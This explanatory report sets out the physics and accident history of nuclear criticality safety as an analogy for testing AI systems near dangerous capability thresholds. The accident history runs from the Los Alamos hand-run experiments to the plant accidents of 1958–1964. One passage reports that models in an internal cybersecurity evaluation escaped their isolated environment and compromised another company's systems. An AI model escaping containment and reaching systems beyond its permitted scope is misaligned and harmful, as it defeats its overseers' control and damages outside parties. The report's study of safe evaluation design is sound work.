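# Nuclear criticality safety and what it offers the testing of AI systems near dangerous capability thresholds

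## What criticality safety controls, and why AI testers look to it

Nuclear criticality safety is the engineering discipline of preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions in fissile material, the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain one. Fuel factories, reprocessing plants, laboratories and waste stores depend on it because they hold such material outside a reactor. The discipline grew out of accidents between 1945 and the 1960s, and American engineers have since set down its rules in the ANSI/ANS-8 family of standards. It interests people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities because its practitioners have long worked near a threshold that people cannot sense and should not cross by mistake.

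### Fission, chain reactions and k

The nucleus, or core, of an atom contains protons and usually neutrons, which have no electric charge. When a nucleus of fissile uranium or plutonium absorbs a free neutron, it may split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy, radiation and a few new neutrons. Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), a self-study guide for fissionable material handlers and criticality safety officers, compares a neutron to a bullet fired in a random direction across a large room. The bullet might leave the room without hitting anything, or it might lodge in an object. But some of the objects are boxes of bullets, and hitting one sends a few more bullets flying.

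A chain reaction occurs when one fission causes another, which causes a third, and so on. A few chains do no harm if they die out. Whether they do depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and any chain reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the chain reaction just sustains itself, a state called criticality. If k is above 1, the material is supercritical and the number of fissions grows with each generation.

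Definitions of k vary slightly. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, compares the number of neutrons in successive generations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material* (2022) divides the neutrons produced by the chain reaction by those lost to absorption and leakage. Under both definitions, a system is critical at k = 1.

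Reactor operators hold k at 1 on purpose. In a fuel factory the same state is an accident, and it usually involves an excursion, an unplanned burst of fission power. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the burst normally releases enough energy to boil, melt or push apart the material within seconds, which makes it subcritical again. Buildings and equipment tend to suffer little damage, but people close by may receive a lethal dose of radiation before they know that anything has happened. The IAEA's general scheme for nuclear safety includes a layer of defence for controlling an accident once it has begun. The agency considers that layer "not directly applicable" to criticality accidents because most start almost instantly and without warning signs, so nearly all the effort has to go into prevention.

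### Why the last steps count for more

Subcritical material, whose k is below 1, can still multiply neutrons from a steady source, and the arithmetic of this multiplication is the most useful physics for the comparison with AI. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, part of a 1993 US Department of Energy training handbook, gives an example in which k is 0.6 and the source adds 100 neutrons in every generation. The first generation has 100 neutrons. Those produce 60 in the second generation, and the source adds another 100, making 160. The third generation has 196 and the fourth about 218. The total keeps rising by smaller amounts until it levels off at 250, so the material has multiplied the source by 2.5.

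The general rule follows from adding up the generations. If the source supplies S neutrons per generation, the latest batch contributes S, the descendants of the batch before it contribute kS, those of the batch before that contribute k²S, and so on. The sum is

S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S/(1 − k).

The multiplication is therefore 1/(1 − k), as long as k is less than 1. The material multiplies the source by 10 at k = 0.9, by 100 at k = 0.99, and by 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1 the formula has no finite answer, and the neutron level keeps rising as long as the source is running.

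Equal increases in k therefore have very different effects. A rise from 0.81 to 0.90 takes the multiplication from about 5 to 10. A second equal rise, from 0.90 to 0.99, takes it from 10 to 100, and a third would take the material well past criticality. Someone who saw only the first rise and expected the second to have a similar effect would badly underestimate it.

The neutron level also takes longer to settle as k rises. It comes within 1% of its final value after ten generations at k = 0.6, but needs about 460 at k = 0.99. The generations are very short, but this still matters for measurement because an early reading understates the final level, most of all when the material is closest to criticality.

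In the textbook case, an experimenter can use the formula to calculate k from the measured multiplication. For example, a multiplication of 100 means that k is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the critical value of 1. Few plant workers have such a measurement available. The IAEA warns that a plant can drift towards criticality with no obvious indication that k is increasing, and it wants workers who encounter an unforeseen deviation to consult the criticality safety staff immediately.

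### The quantities that staff control

Nobody in a plant turns a dial marked k. Staff control the physical conditions that determine it, and the main ones are these:

| Quantity | Which way it pushes k |
| --- | --- |
| Mass | More fissile material raises k, because a neutron has more chances to cause a fission. |
| Geometry | A compact shape such as a sphere raises k. A long thin vessel or a flat slab lowers it, because more neutrons reach the surface and escape. |
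| Concentration | More fissile material in each litre raises k, up to a point. |
| Moderation | Light materials such as water slow neutrons down, and slow neutrons split the most common fissile nuclei more readily. Adding a moderator raises k up to a point, after which it captures too many neutrons and k falls. |
| Reflection | Material around the outside sends escaping neutrons back in and raises k. |
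| Absorbers | Substances such as boron and cadmium capture neutrons without splitting, which lowers k. |
| Interaction between units | Containers that stand close together exchange neutrons, which raises k for the group. Moving them apart lowers it. |

Trainees at Idaho National Laboratory learn an eighth factor, enrichment, which is the share of the uranium that fissions readily. Higher enrichment raises k. The trainees memorise all eight factors with the word "mermaids".

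The quantities in the table interact. Water can moderate, reflect and absorb neutrons, so whether water between two containers raises or lowers k depends on how much there is and where it is. Boron and cadmium capture slow neutrons far better than fast ones, so they may need a moderator beside them to be effective absorbers. The human body is a good reflector because it is mostly water and carbon compounds, and a worker who leans over a vessel can raise k. Two containers that are each safe alone may be unsafe side by side. The IAEA notes that k depends on so many variables that there are many examples of apparently anomalous behaviour, where a change has the opposite effect to the one intuition suggests.

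Geometry stands out among the listed controls because it can work without anyone's attention. A vessel has a favourable geometry if its shape lets enough neutrons escape to keep its intended contents subcritical. A French review of the subject, Clefs CEA's *Criticality accident* (2001), suggests that a small enough volume may by itself prevent any risk. However, the designers' calculation no longer applies if someone fills the vessel with a richer solution than they had in mind or places it next to another vessel.

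Safeguards fall into two broad types, engineered and administrative. Engineered controls are built into equipment and can be passive, like the shape of a vessel, or active, like an automatic valve. Administrative controls depend on people following a rule or procedure, such as weighing a container before it goes into a glovebox. The IAEA ranks passive controls first, active controls second and administrative controls last, and it counts any alarm that requires a person to respond as administrative. It also prefers designs that follow the double contingency principle, under which at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes must happen before a criticality accident is possible.

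Even with good controls, designers leave a safety margin below the estimated critical point rather than aim for a k just under 1, because both their calculations and the plant's measurements contain errors. They set everyday operating limits no higher than the lower edge of that margin, so that staff can notice a deviation and correct it in time.

### Two kinds of work with fissile material

The discussion so far covers process operations, meaning the handling, storage or chemical treatment of fissile material where criticality must never occur. In a critical experiment, by contrast, physicists deliberately approach or reach criticality to measure it. Engineers use the measurements to check their calculations.

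*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) divides 60 known accidents into 22 in process plants and 38 in critical experiments or research reactors. Plant operators are usually not experts in criticality physics, and in normal work they may stand at arm's length from material that could become critical, so the safeguards are meant to prevent even a near-critical arrangement. Experimenters are usually experts and deliberately bring material close to criticality, with shielding or distance to protect them. Los Alamos learned the need for this protection from two deaths in experiments run by hand in 1945 and 1946.

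Hugh Paxton, who worked at the laboratory's experimental site in its early decades, recalls in the foreword to the same review that the person at the controls during one accidental burst exclaimed "a disaster!" The operators were a quarter of a mile away, and neither that burst nor the later ones he has in mind affected them. Paxton calls a serious accident in a Los Alamos process plant "another matter", because the operators there had been relying on safety practices and had no shielding or distance to protect them. The physics was the same in both places, but an error in the plant could do more harm.

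The standards follow this division. ANS's *Nuclear criticality safety in operations with fissionable materials outside reactors* (2014), or ANSI/ANS-8.1, excludes critical experiments, in which people put fissionable material together under controlled conditions. CNSC's *REGDOC-2.4.3*, the Canadian nuclear regulator's document on criticality safety, also excludes them, and the IAEA excludes any facility designed to be critical.

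The Canadian document draws on another standard in the family, ANSI/ANS-8.6, which covers how to measure neutron multiplication safely in place while the material stays subcritical. The fact that engineers wrote a separate standard for this suggests that finding out how close a system is to the threshold can itself be hazardous.

### Tests that carry their own hazard

People who test AI now have the same worry. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In this report, the term means tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

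*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a "gate" as the point beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate resembles k = 1 more than a capability threshold does, because the harm becomes possible there whatever anyone has decided. People choose a capability threshold, much as they choose a plant's operating limit, and they can put it in the wrong place.

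AI testers have no measure as convenient as k. According to CSIS, the same model may take a state laboratory past the threshold and leave a novice far short of it, and performance varies with the prompts, the tools, the time available and the user's skill. One study CSIS cites found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, which tested models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work. No formula converts either result into a distance from the threshold, and a tester who saw only the first could easily overestimate how near the threshold was.

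Many evaluations, such as a written biology test, put people at little risk. But to learn whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it tools, a target and room to try, so if the model has the ability, the test itself is dangerous. A less realistic test would be safer but would reveal less. CSIS accepts that loss. It argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce things like classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that they should not do so after recent containment failures. The failure it mainly has in mind became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

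An evaluation of that kind is more like a critical experiment than a plant operation, because the testers approach the threshold on purpose to find out where the model stands. Everyday use of a released model is more like a plant operation, since most users are not experts and the developer wants the dangerous state never to arise. This complicates borrowing from criticality safety, because ANSI/ANS-8.1 covers plant operations but expressly excludes critical experiments. If a test near a threshold may itself expose people to the hazard it measures, the testers need to know which protections must be working before they start and who would be exposed if the result is worse than expected.

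## Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946: two deaths in hand-run experiments

In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, ran critical experiments by hand. They needed to know when fissile material would sustain a chain reaction, and they could not yet calculate this reliably. An experimenter stood beside the assembly, the set of parts under test, and added pieces while tracking the rise in neutron multiplication on counters. Two of these men died after accidents nine months apart, both involving the same core of fissile material.

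### Two slips

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was conducting an experiment alone, with an Army guard present. He was adding blocks that reflect escaping neutrons back into the core. As he moved the last block into position, he saw from the counters that it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to pull his hand back, but the block slipped and fell onto the assembly. He pushed it off and took the rest apart. McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at about 510 rem (the rem is a unit that accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body). He died 28 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

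Daghlian understood the counters' warning, which was correct, but he could act on it only if he kept his grip on the brick.

Louis Slotin's accident happened during a demonstration on 21 May 1946. He was due to return to research in Chicago, and according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) he was training a replacement. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints an account that Raemer Schreiber, a colleague in the room, wrote a week later. A physicist named Graves, who planned to do his own experiments while Slotin was away, asked to see how it was done. Slotin first said that he did not have the right materials, then remembered that some cores had arrived that morning for other work and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. Schreiber went on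 with his own task, assuming that Slotin had done this before and knew how far he could safely go.

Slotin lowered the last reflecting piece by hand, with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The piece dropped into place. Schreiber turned at a noise or a sudden movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the piece off, probably within half a second, but he had already received about 2,100 rem. He died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

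Slotin's burst involved about a third as many fissions as Daghlian's, yet his dose was about four times as large. Even a small burst can kill someone who is close enough. Nobody could have been expected to react much faster than Slotin did.

### What the laboratory already knew

Enrico Fermi's team had already used several built-in means of shutdown when they started the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. At Los Alamos, a 1945 experiment nicknamed the Dragon produced short, deliberate bursts of fission. The observers stood behind concrete blocks and started the experiment by pulling a cord. Malenfant reports that two of the bursts were much larger than planned, though nobody received more than 25 rep, an older unit close to the modern rad. In June 1945 another assembly became critical sooner than expected while staff were filling its tank with water. It had no shutdown device, and the valves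 for filling and draining the tank were 15 feet apart. Three people were exposed, two of them to 66 rep.

After Daghlian's death, the laboratory banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone. Slotin followed that rule, since seven other people were with him. But Schreiber was busy with something else, and nobody had the job of objecting. Schreiber wrote that the observers had agreed to the procedure by staying silent. Their presence did not prevent the slip, and it exposed them to the radiation.

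Schreiber did not think Slotin had been criminally negligent, because the monitors were running, there were enough observers, and Slotin had provided wedges to keep the reflecting piece from dropping. Malenfant, writing fifty years later, is much harsher. He describes an experiment done on the spur of the moment in a cluttered room, with no detailed plan or record, in the presence of people who had no part in it. He blames management for not requiring effective controls after the earlier accidents. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber was defending Slotin by the laboratory's standards and Malenfant was criticising those standards.

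Hugh Paxton's early history of the field, printed in Schlesser's Los Alamos training course *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, attributes the hand-run experiments to wartime urgency. That can only be part of the explanation, because Japan had announced its surrender several days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's took place the following spring.

### A quarter of a mile away

After Slotin's accident, the deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had a building for doing the work by remote control. The new building stood a quarter of a mile from its control room, and the first remote experiment took place on 13 April 1947, according to *Lest We Forget*, a letter to the editor of the Los Alamos Daily Post. On Schreiber's recommendation, according to the letter, a third person joined the two operators to watch for mistakes and point them out without taking part. Oak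 Ridge and Hanford, two other American nuclear sites, put their experiments in shielded cells instead.

Some work by hand continued. Malenfant considers some of this inevitable, because somebody has to assemble the parts before anyone can operate them remotely. The change also didn't cover every test. In December 1949 an operator at Los Alamos was checking two new control rods in a small reactor by lifting and dropping them by hand. One rod was enough to keep the reactor subcritical, so lifting them one at a time was safe, but he then lifted both. Nearly all the instruments were off, and nobody noticed the excursion immediately. The operator received 2.5 rad.

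Excursions also continued in the remote experiments. McLaughlin and colleagues list 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments. Five happened in working reactors and 33 in critical facilities, where researchers were studying the properties of the assembly itself. They record 12 deaths, in eight of the 38 accidents.

Distance mattered because shutdown equipment cannot always act in time. Fission releases most of its neutrons at once, but a small share emerge later, over seconds or minutes. Just above criticality, the chain reaction still depends on those late neutrons, so its power rises slowly enough for people or instruments to respond. Beyond a point called prompt criticality, the reaction can grow without them, and its power can multiply within millionths of a second.

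In three later accidents, distance and shielding protected the people but not the equipment or the building. At Hanford in 1951 an excursion contaminated the experimental area, a fire broke out during the clean-up, and the staff abandoned the building. In February 1957 an assembly at Los Alamos called Lady Godiva, which staff used to produce controlled bursts, released about 12 times its usual energy. The burst damaged it beyond practical repair, but the operators were a quarter of a mile away and received no significant dose. At Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California in 1963, part of an assembly melted and burned inside a heavily shielded vault, and nobody received more than 0.12 rem.

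The Los Alamos designers allowed for an accident with 10¹⁹ fissions, about 80 times as many as in the 1957 burst. In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues concluded that distance, with shielding in some places, would protect staff from an accident of that size.

### Careful steps and faulty shutdowns

Experimenters also tried to avoid excursions by approaching criticality in steps. The method turns the formula for subcritical multiplication upside down. With M for the multiplication, it becomes

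1/M = 1 − k.

As k rises towards 1, 1/M falls towards zero. After each addition, the experimenter waits for the neutron level to settle, measures M and plots 1/M on a graph. Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of the critical point before anyone reaches it. The points may not fall on a straight line, so the estimate becomes more reliable as the steps get smaller and closer to the critical point.

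In April 1952, a team at Los Alamos did not graph its measurements, although the operating rules required it. Two people had independently made the same error in their calculations, and the resulting assembly went well past criticality. McLaughlin and colleagues note that a plot of the earlier measurements clearly shows that the team should not have attempted the assembly. Nobody received any radiation, because the team was operating by remote control. The second person's calculation had not exposed the error, but the graph would have given the team evidence from the assembly itself.

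The method can fail even when people follow it. In the Hanford accident, the operators withdrew a safety rod in steps but did not wait long enough between them. At Livermore, the team had completed seven measurements without trouble, and the eighth step looked normal until the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical. The investigators believe that some parts had caught slightly out of position and then settled into place, adding all at once the reactivity that the team had meant to add gradually.

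In two other accidents the shutdown device helped cause the burst. On 1 February 1951 a team at Los Alamos had finished measuring an assembly of two separate pieces in water. The multiplication was 65.5, which corresponds to a k of about 0.985. When the team triggered the shutdown, the fastest of the devices began to lift one piece out. This movement first brought the pieces into a more reactive position, and the force of the water swung them closer together, so the assembly passed prompt criticality. Nobody was exposed, and the area was back in use two days later.

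On 1 February 1956 a team at Oak Ridge was slowly adding fissile solution to a tank when the power began to rise faster than they wanted. They switched the controls to drain the tank, and the operators and the instruments triggered the shutdown almost simultaneously. A neutron-absorbing sheet dropped into the solution. Investigators think the sheet set off waves that briefly gathered the liquid into a more reactive shape. The power burst threw a considerable amount of solution out of the tank, but the largest dose was only 0.6 rem.

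In both cases the device would have made the assembly subcritical if it had reached its final position without disturbing anything, but the designers had not allowed for what would happen while the device was moving into place.

### Accidents beside the assembly

Remote control protects people only while they stay away from the equipment. In March 1963, two men at Sarov, a Soviet weapons laboratory then known as Arzamas-16, were adjusting machinery with an assembly still in place. They accidentally brought its parts together and received doses of about 370 and 550 rem. The automatic shutdown did not work because its detectors were not operating. Both men developed radiation sickness but lived for decades.

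Two specialists at another Soviet laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, died after an accident in April 1968. They had built one assembly during the day and stayed on that Friday evening to build another with a single change, which the senior man expected to have little effect. They had to stand nearby for one step because the equipment could not do it by remote control. They had left part of the machine in its daytime position, which removed the safety margin for that step. The instrument that should have warned them was switched off, and nobody was in the control room, where the rules required a third specialist. The investigators noted that the senior man had ignored the rule that "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." They blamed overconfidence and haste (the two had theatre tickets for that evening).

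The last fatal accident on the list happened at Sarov on 17 June 1997. By then, operators brought the two halves of an assembly together from a control room separated from the experimental hall by thick concrete, but a technician first had to build the halves by hand. The technician that day, A. N. Zakharov, had carried out several hundred experiments. He was repeating one from 1972 and miscopied one digit of the measurements from the old logbook, so the part he built was more reactive than he believed.

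Another component then slipped from Zakharov's gloved hand and landed on the assembly. He saw a flash and felt heat. The automatic system lowered the table under the assembly, but too late to prevent the exposure, and the assembly remained critical. Zakharov left the hall, closed the doors and told his colleagues that he thought the dose would kill him. The IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001) estimates his average neutron dose at about 14 gray, or 1,400 rad, with far more to his hands. He died 66 hours after the accident. Nobody else received a significant dose. The chain reaction continued for six and a half days, until a team pulled the assembly apart with a remotely operated suction device.

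Zakharov had broken at least two rules. He was alone, although the procedures required a supervisor in the hall with him, and McLaughlin and colleagues add that he had not completed the required paperwork. Klein (1998), in *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16*, also writes that nobody had independently reviewed the plan, that Zakharov was in a hurry, and that the compulsory audible monitor was reportedly not working properly. These points are less certain because Klein relied largely on press reports while waiting for the official ones. He also thought that Zakharov had left out the neutron source that makes rising multiplication easy to detect, but the later Los Alamos review records one in the assembly.

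A supervisor in the hall might not have stopped a component from slipping, but a reviewer who compared the plan with the logbook would have had a good chance of finding the wrong digit. The IAEA did not want to rely on either. It concluded that no organisation can be certain people will follow its procedures, and called for effective engineered controls, with automation wherever practicable.

### A separate standard for experiments

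McLaughlin and colleagues caution that, because experimenters expect criticality, the lessons from their accidents "do not contribute directly" to safety in process operations. Experimenters need to know, among other things, how to approach criticality slowly, where to stand and how to shut the assembly down. Plant workers should never approach criticality, and they usually have no device that can shut down a vessel of solution. In some plants, shielding changes which precautions are needed, and another standard, ANSI/ANS-8.10, allows for that.

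Critical experiments have their own standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (ANSI/ANS-1, 2000). A subcommittee approved the first version in 1966, and the 2000 edition, reaffirmed in 2024, is still current. According to its foreword, these experiments have a higher probability of an accidental excursion than anyone would tolerate in a reactor. One reason is that staff often cannot know the exact settings for the controls or shutdown devices in advance, because the experiment is meant to find them. The foreword describes the higher probability as acceptable because an assembly holds far less radioactive material and internal energy than a power-producing reactor, and a properly designed facility can protect the people nearby.

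AI testers can accept a higher chance of an accident on the same grounds only if they can limit the harm as reliably. A quarter of a mile of desert protects people from a burst of neutrons, but it would not limit the harm from a model that gets onto an outside network.

The standard's rules on staffing and planning address several of the failures described above. Management must clearly assign responsibility for safe operation to a single line of command. Staff must have initial and continuing training for their assigned work. Each facility needs written limits, based on a safety assessment and approved by management and the regulator. Every new programme of experiments needs a written description, an independent review and formal approval, so an improvised demonstration like Slotin's would not be allowed. The standard defines remote operation as a planned step towards criticality with nobody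 in the area where an accident could harm them.

Unless the system is already well understood, Malenfant wants experimenters to approach criticality in steps, plot each result and have someone verify it independently before the next step. All the operators must agree to continue. If they cannot, work stops until an independent reviewer has looked at the problem.

The shutdown rules in ANSI/ANS-1 are stricter still. Each assembly must have at least two safety devices that activate automatically at a preset radiation level and that staff can trigger by hand. Each device must be able to shut down the assembly on its own, and must remove reactivity (roughly, lower k) faster than any anticipated operation can add it. At least two detectors must be able to trigger a shutdown independently. The devices and detectors must also work independently of the ordinary control system, so a fault in the controls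 does not disable the protection.

The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) confirms that each device must leave the assembly subcritical by at least one "dollar", the distance between criticality and prompt criticality. If a device loses power, the assembly must shut down. In Daghlian's and Slotin's experiments, by contrast, losing hold of a piece took the assembly past criticality.

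## Plant accidents from 1958 to 1964 and the standards that followed

By 1947 the Los Alamos experimenters were working a quarter of a mile from their assemblies, but workers in most plants that processed fissile material still stood beside their tanks and relied on safety practices alone. American plants had six criticality accidents between 1958 and 1964. Three of them, at Y-12, Los Alamos and Wood River Junction, happened in plants that recovered uranium or plutonium from scrap, and the last two were fatal. In all three, concentrated material ended up in a large vessel that staff expected to hold something harmless.

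### Y-12, 16 June 1958

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, dissolved scrap containing enriched uranium in acid, purified and concentrated the solution, and converted the uranium to a solid. The older C-1 Wing relied mainly on administrative controls, such as limits on batch size. The new B-1 Wing had slim tanks of favourable geometry and could handle stronger solutions. *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958), an investigation by the plant's operator, Union Carbide Nuclear Company, reports that the last stage of the new line was not ready in June 1958, so staff temporarily piped the strong solution from B-1 to C-1 for conversion. Three supervisors in separate areas shared a job that one supervisor would have done in the finished plant.

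C-1 had a few slim tanks to receive this solution. At each monthly stocktake, workers dismantled and cleaned the tanks, then filled them with water to check for leaks. They drained the water into a 55-gallon drum, which was wide enough for strong uranium solution to become critical. Two rules should have kept the drum out of the area or made it safe. One banned transferring process liquids from a favourable-geometry vessel into any other kind, and the other required a neutron absorber in any unsafe container for dilute liquids. Staff thought neither applied to a leak test, because the tanks were clean and held only water. They were also used to large vessels in C-1. But only one valve now separated the drum from the strong solution in B-1.

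That valve was probably slightly open on the night before the accident, since investigators later found that it did not leak when shut. At about 1 a.m. the night foreman saw liquid in a glass pipe in C-1 and told an operator to drain it. By 5 a.m. there was liquid in the pipe again. The foreman closed a second valve, which stopped the flow into the pipe but made the solution back up into the tanks due for a leak test. Accounts conflict on whether he told the next shift, and nobody put it in the log. The foreman in charge of the tests knew that workers had cleaned the tanks the week before, so he did not check the level gauges. He did send an operator to check the valve from B-1, and the operator forced it tightly shut at about 1.30 p.m., but by then the solution was already in the tanks.

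When the operators opened the drain, the uranium solution ran out before the water. A man with six years' experience stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual. He knew the distinctive yellow of strong uranium solution well, but did not react to it for about 15 minutes. Then he saw fumes, stepped back, and saw a blue flash. The siren sounded almost immediately and everyone left. The chain reaction rose and fell for about 20 minutes, until the water had diluted the solution enough to stop it.

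Eight men received estimated doses of between 29 and 461 rem. All left hospital within weeks, and the investigators credited the quick evacuation with preventing deaths. Y-12's later account, *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident*, says that all eight suffered long-term health effects, including cancers. Bill Clark, the last survivor, had the lowest estimate in 1958, 29 rem, but he accepts a 2002 estimate of 165 rem.

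Most of the recovery plant was running again within three days. The investigators recommended keeping portable unsafe containers away from favourable-geometry equipment as far as possible, and making communication between shifts more formal than was usual in the chemical industry.

Before the accident, Y-12's staff had recorded 25 violations of criticality limits in the five years from 1952. Most did not come close to criticality, but in 1956 someone poured enriched solution into an unsafe container, and a slightly greater depth could have made it critical. Partly because of such incidents, the company was replacing administrative controls with favourable geometry. The accident happened during the changeover, when strong solution from the new system reached an area where people still worked as they had under the old one.

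### Los Alamos, 30 December 1958

The plutonium plant at Los Alamos recovered plutonium from slag, used crucibles and other leftovers. Its solutions were normally so dilute that staff considered the process relatively safe. The danger came from the solids that settled in the tanks. Under the standard procedure, workers moved these solids separately, filtered them out and treated them in favourable-geometry equipment.

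This plant was also in the middle of a stocktake, and staff were cleaning out the tanks. The investigating committee at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959), which included Hugh Paxton, concluded that workers had washed solids from two vessels into a third without filtering them, and had then moved the mixture to a large tank for treating solvent. Heat, acid and radiation broke down the plant's solvent into products that bind plutonium, and the solids were rich in these products. The solids held about 35 times as much plutonium as the committee expected in the solutions around them. Acid in the wash broke up an emulsion in the tank and let the solvent take up the plutonium. The solvent then floated to the top in a layer just too thin to be critical.

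At 4.35 p.m., near the end of the last working day before the New Year holiday, an operator switched on the stirrer. The stirrer pushed liquid up the tank wall and thickened the layer in the middle, taking that layer past prompt criticality. Continued stirring then mixed the layers and diluted the plutonium, so there was only one burst.

The operator was looking into the tank through a sight glass when the burst knocked him off a small ladder. He ran outside calling that he was "burning up". Two colleagues came to help. Someone apparently suspected an acid burn, so they led him past the tank to a shower. His upper body had received roughly 12,000 rem, and he died early on 1 January. His colleagues received 134 and 53 rem.

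The laboratory had completed a criticality review of the whole plant about a month before the accident. It already planned to replace the large tanks with slimmer vessels in the summer of 1959. Procedures had kept the plant safe for more than seven years, and the reviewers thought they would be adequate for another six to eight months. After the accident, the laboratory sped up the order for the new vessels and installed them before restarting the plant, which took about six weeks. It also decided to block spare transfer lines, install radiation alarms, hold evacuation drills and teach operators the basics of criticality.

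### Wood River Junction, 24 July 1964

The United Nuclear plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, had been open for four months. It recovered enriched uranium from scrap left over from making reactor fuel. Near the end of the process, the purified solution bubbled through a cleaning liquid, trichloroethane, which removed traces of solvent. The designers expected each batch to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. The used liquid retained a little uranium that the company wanted to recover.

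In April staff worked out a way to recover this uranium by shaking the liquid with sodium carbonate in narrow bottles, but the work was tedious. On 16 July, with a large backlog to clear, a supervisor let an operator use a much wider vessel, meant for mixing sodium carbonate, provided the uranium content was very low. An operator on another shift also learned of the new method. The plant's licence covered neither method.

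The day before the accident, an evaporator broke down. While cleaning it, workers found a plug of uranium crystals in a pipe, dissolved it, and drained the strong solution into bottles identical to those that held the used cleaning liquid. They labelled these bottles correctly. On the evening of 24 July, an operator asked his supervisor whether he needed to wash any of the cleaning liquid, and the supervisor said no. The operator went to do it anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty bottle, and picked up a bottle of the strong solution. Its label turned up later on the floor beside his cart. He carried the bottle to the third floor and poured it into the wide vessel while the stirrer was running.

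There was a flash, and solution splashed over the operator and onto the ceiling. He fell, got up and ran to an emergency building about 180 metres away. He had received about 10,000 rad, and he died 49 hours later.

An hour and a half after the burst, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went back in to drain the vessel. The superintendent removed the bottle and turned off the stirrer. As the whirlpool flattened, the solution became critical again. The alarm was still sounding from the first burst, so neither man knew there had been a second. Investigators inferred it later because the men's doses, about 60 and 100 rad, were too high for what they said they had done.

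The regulator had not visited the plant in the 131 days since it opened, and McLaughlin and colleagues cite this to argue that regulators should watch the work themselves. They also recommend putting all procedure changes in writing and letting nobody back in after an evacuation, except perhaps to save a life, until specialists understand the accident and someone has approved a plan.

### What the 22 accidents have in common

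McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed all 22 known process accidents, which occurred in the Soviet Union and Russia, the United States, Britain and Japan. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. Liquids are harder to control than solids because they leak, flow and collect in unexpected places. Mixing fissile material with water also greatly reduces the amount needed for criticality. The accidents killed nine people, and three survivors had limbs amputated. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper from the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, adds that at least 36 others received significant doses. Those who died had been within about a metre of the accident, and the others within about five metres.

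None of the accidents happened in storage or transport. McLaughlin and colleagues find this unsurprising because storage is simple and transport rules require far more layers of protection than would be practical in a working plant.

Every accident had more than one cause. The Y-12 investigators thought it highly likely that the accident would not have happened without the drum, without the unnoticed flow between the wings, or if someone had recognised the liquid. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the 22 accidents solely to equipment failure. They call human actions the dominant cause in all 22, but also assign some responsibility for each to supervisors, senior managers and regulators.

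The reviewers also attribute no accident to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. A correct calculation protects people only if the plant is in the condition the specialist assumed. The slim tanks at Y-12 were safe for the strong solution, but the solution ended up in a drum. Many of the accidents, including all three described here, happened during unusual work such as a stocktake or an improvised wash. The reviewers draw no firm conclusion from this because there are so few cases.

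### What an alarm can do

A criticality alarm sounds when it detects the radiation from an excursion, so that people can leave. Union Carbide Nuclear Company's investigators noted that radiation instruments generally cannot predict an excursion, so an alarm cannot protect people from the first burst. It can still save lives, because in most of the 22 accidents the chain reaction continued or restarted.

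The earliest known process accident happened in 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, in a building with no criticality alarm, where the workers had no training in criticality. Two men were moving solution between vessels when one saw a vessel foam and felt that it was hot. They moved the liquid to other vessels, reported nothing and finished their shift. The man who had felt the heat fell ill two days later and eventually lost both legs. At the same site in 1960, a worker heard one detector sounding on and off and left the room to report it. Shortly afterwards, the whole alarm system sounded. McLaughlin and colleagues think that leaving may have saved his life.

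An alarm also has to be quick, and people have to believe it. At Y-12 the sirens took three to five seconds to become audible, and the first few seconds were the most dangerous. One man mistook the siren for a centrifuge. Two others walked towards the drum on their way out because they could not tell from the alarm where the accident was. At a plant in Idaho in 1959, local alarms went off so often that workers had learned to wait for a second or third alarm before leaving. They then all left by the normal exit instead of the marked evacuation route, which caused a bottleneck even with the small night crew.

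Training may have helped at Y-12. In February and March 1958, about 1,000 supervisors and workers had attended a session that described an accident much like the one in June. The session did not make anyone question the drum, but people left at once when the siren sounded.

### From a classified guide to 18 standards

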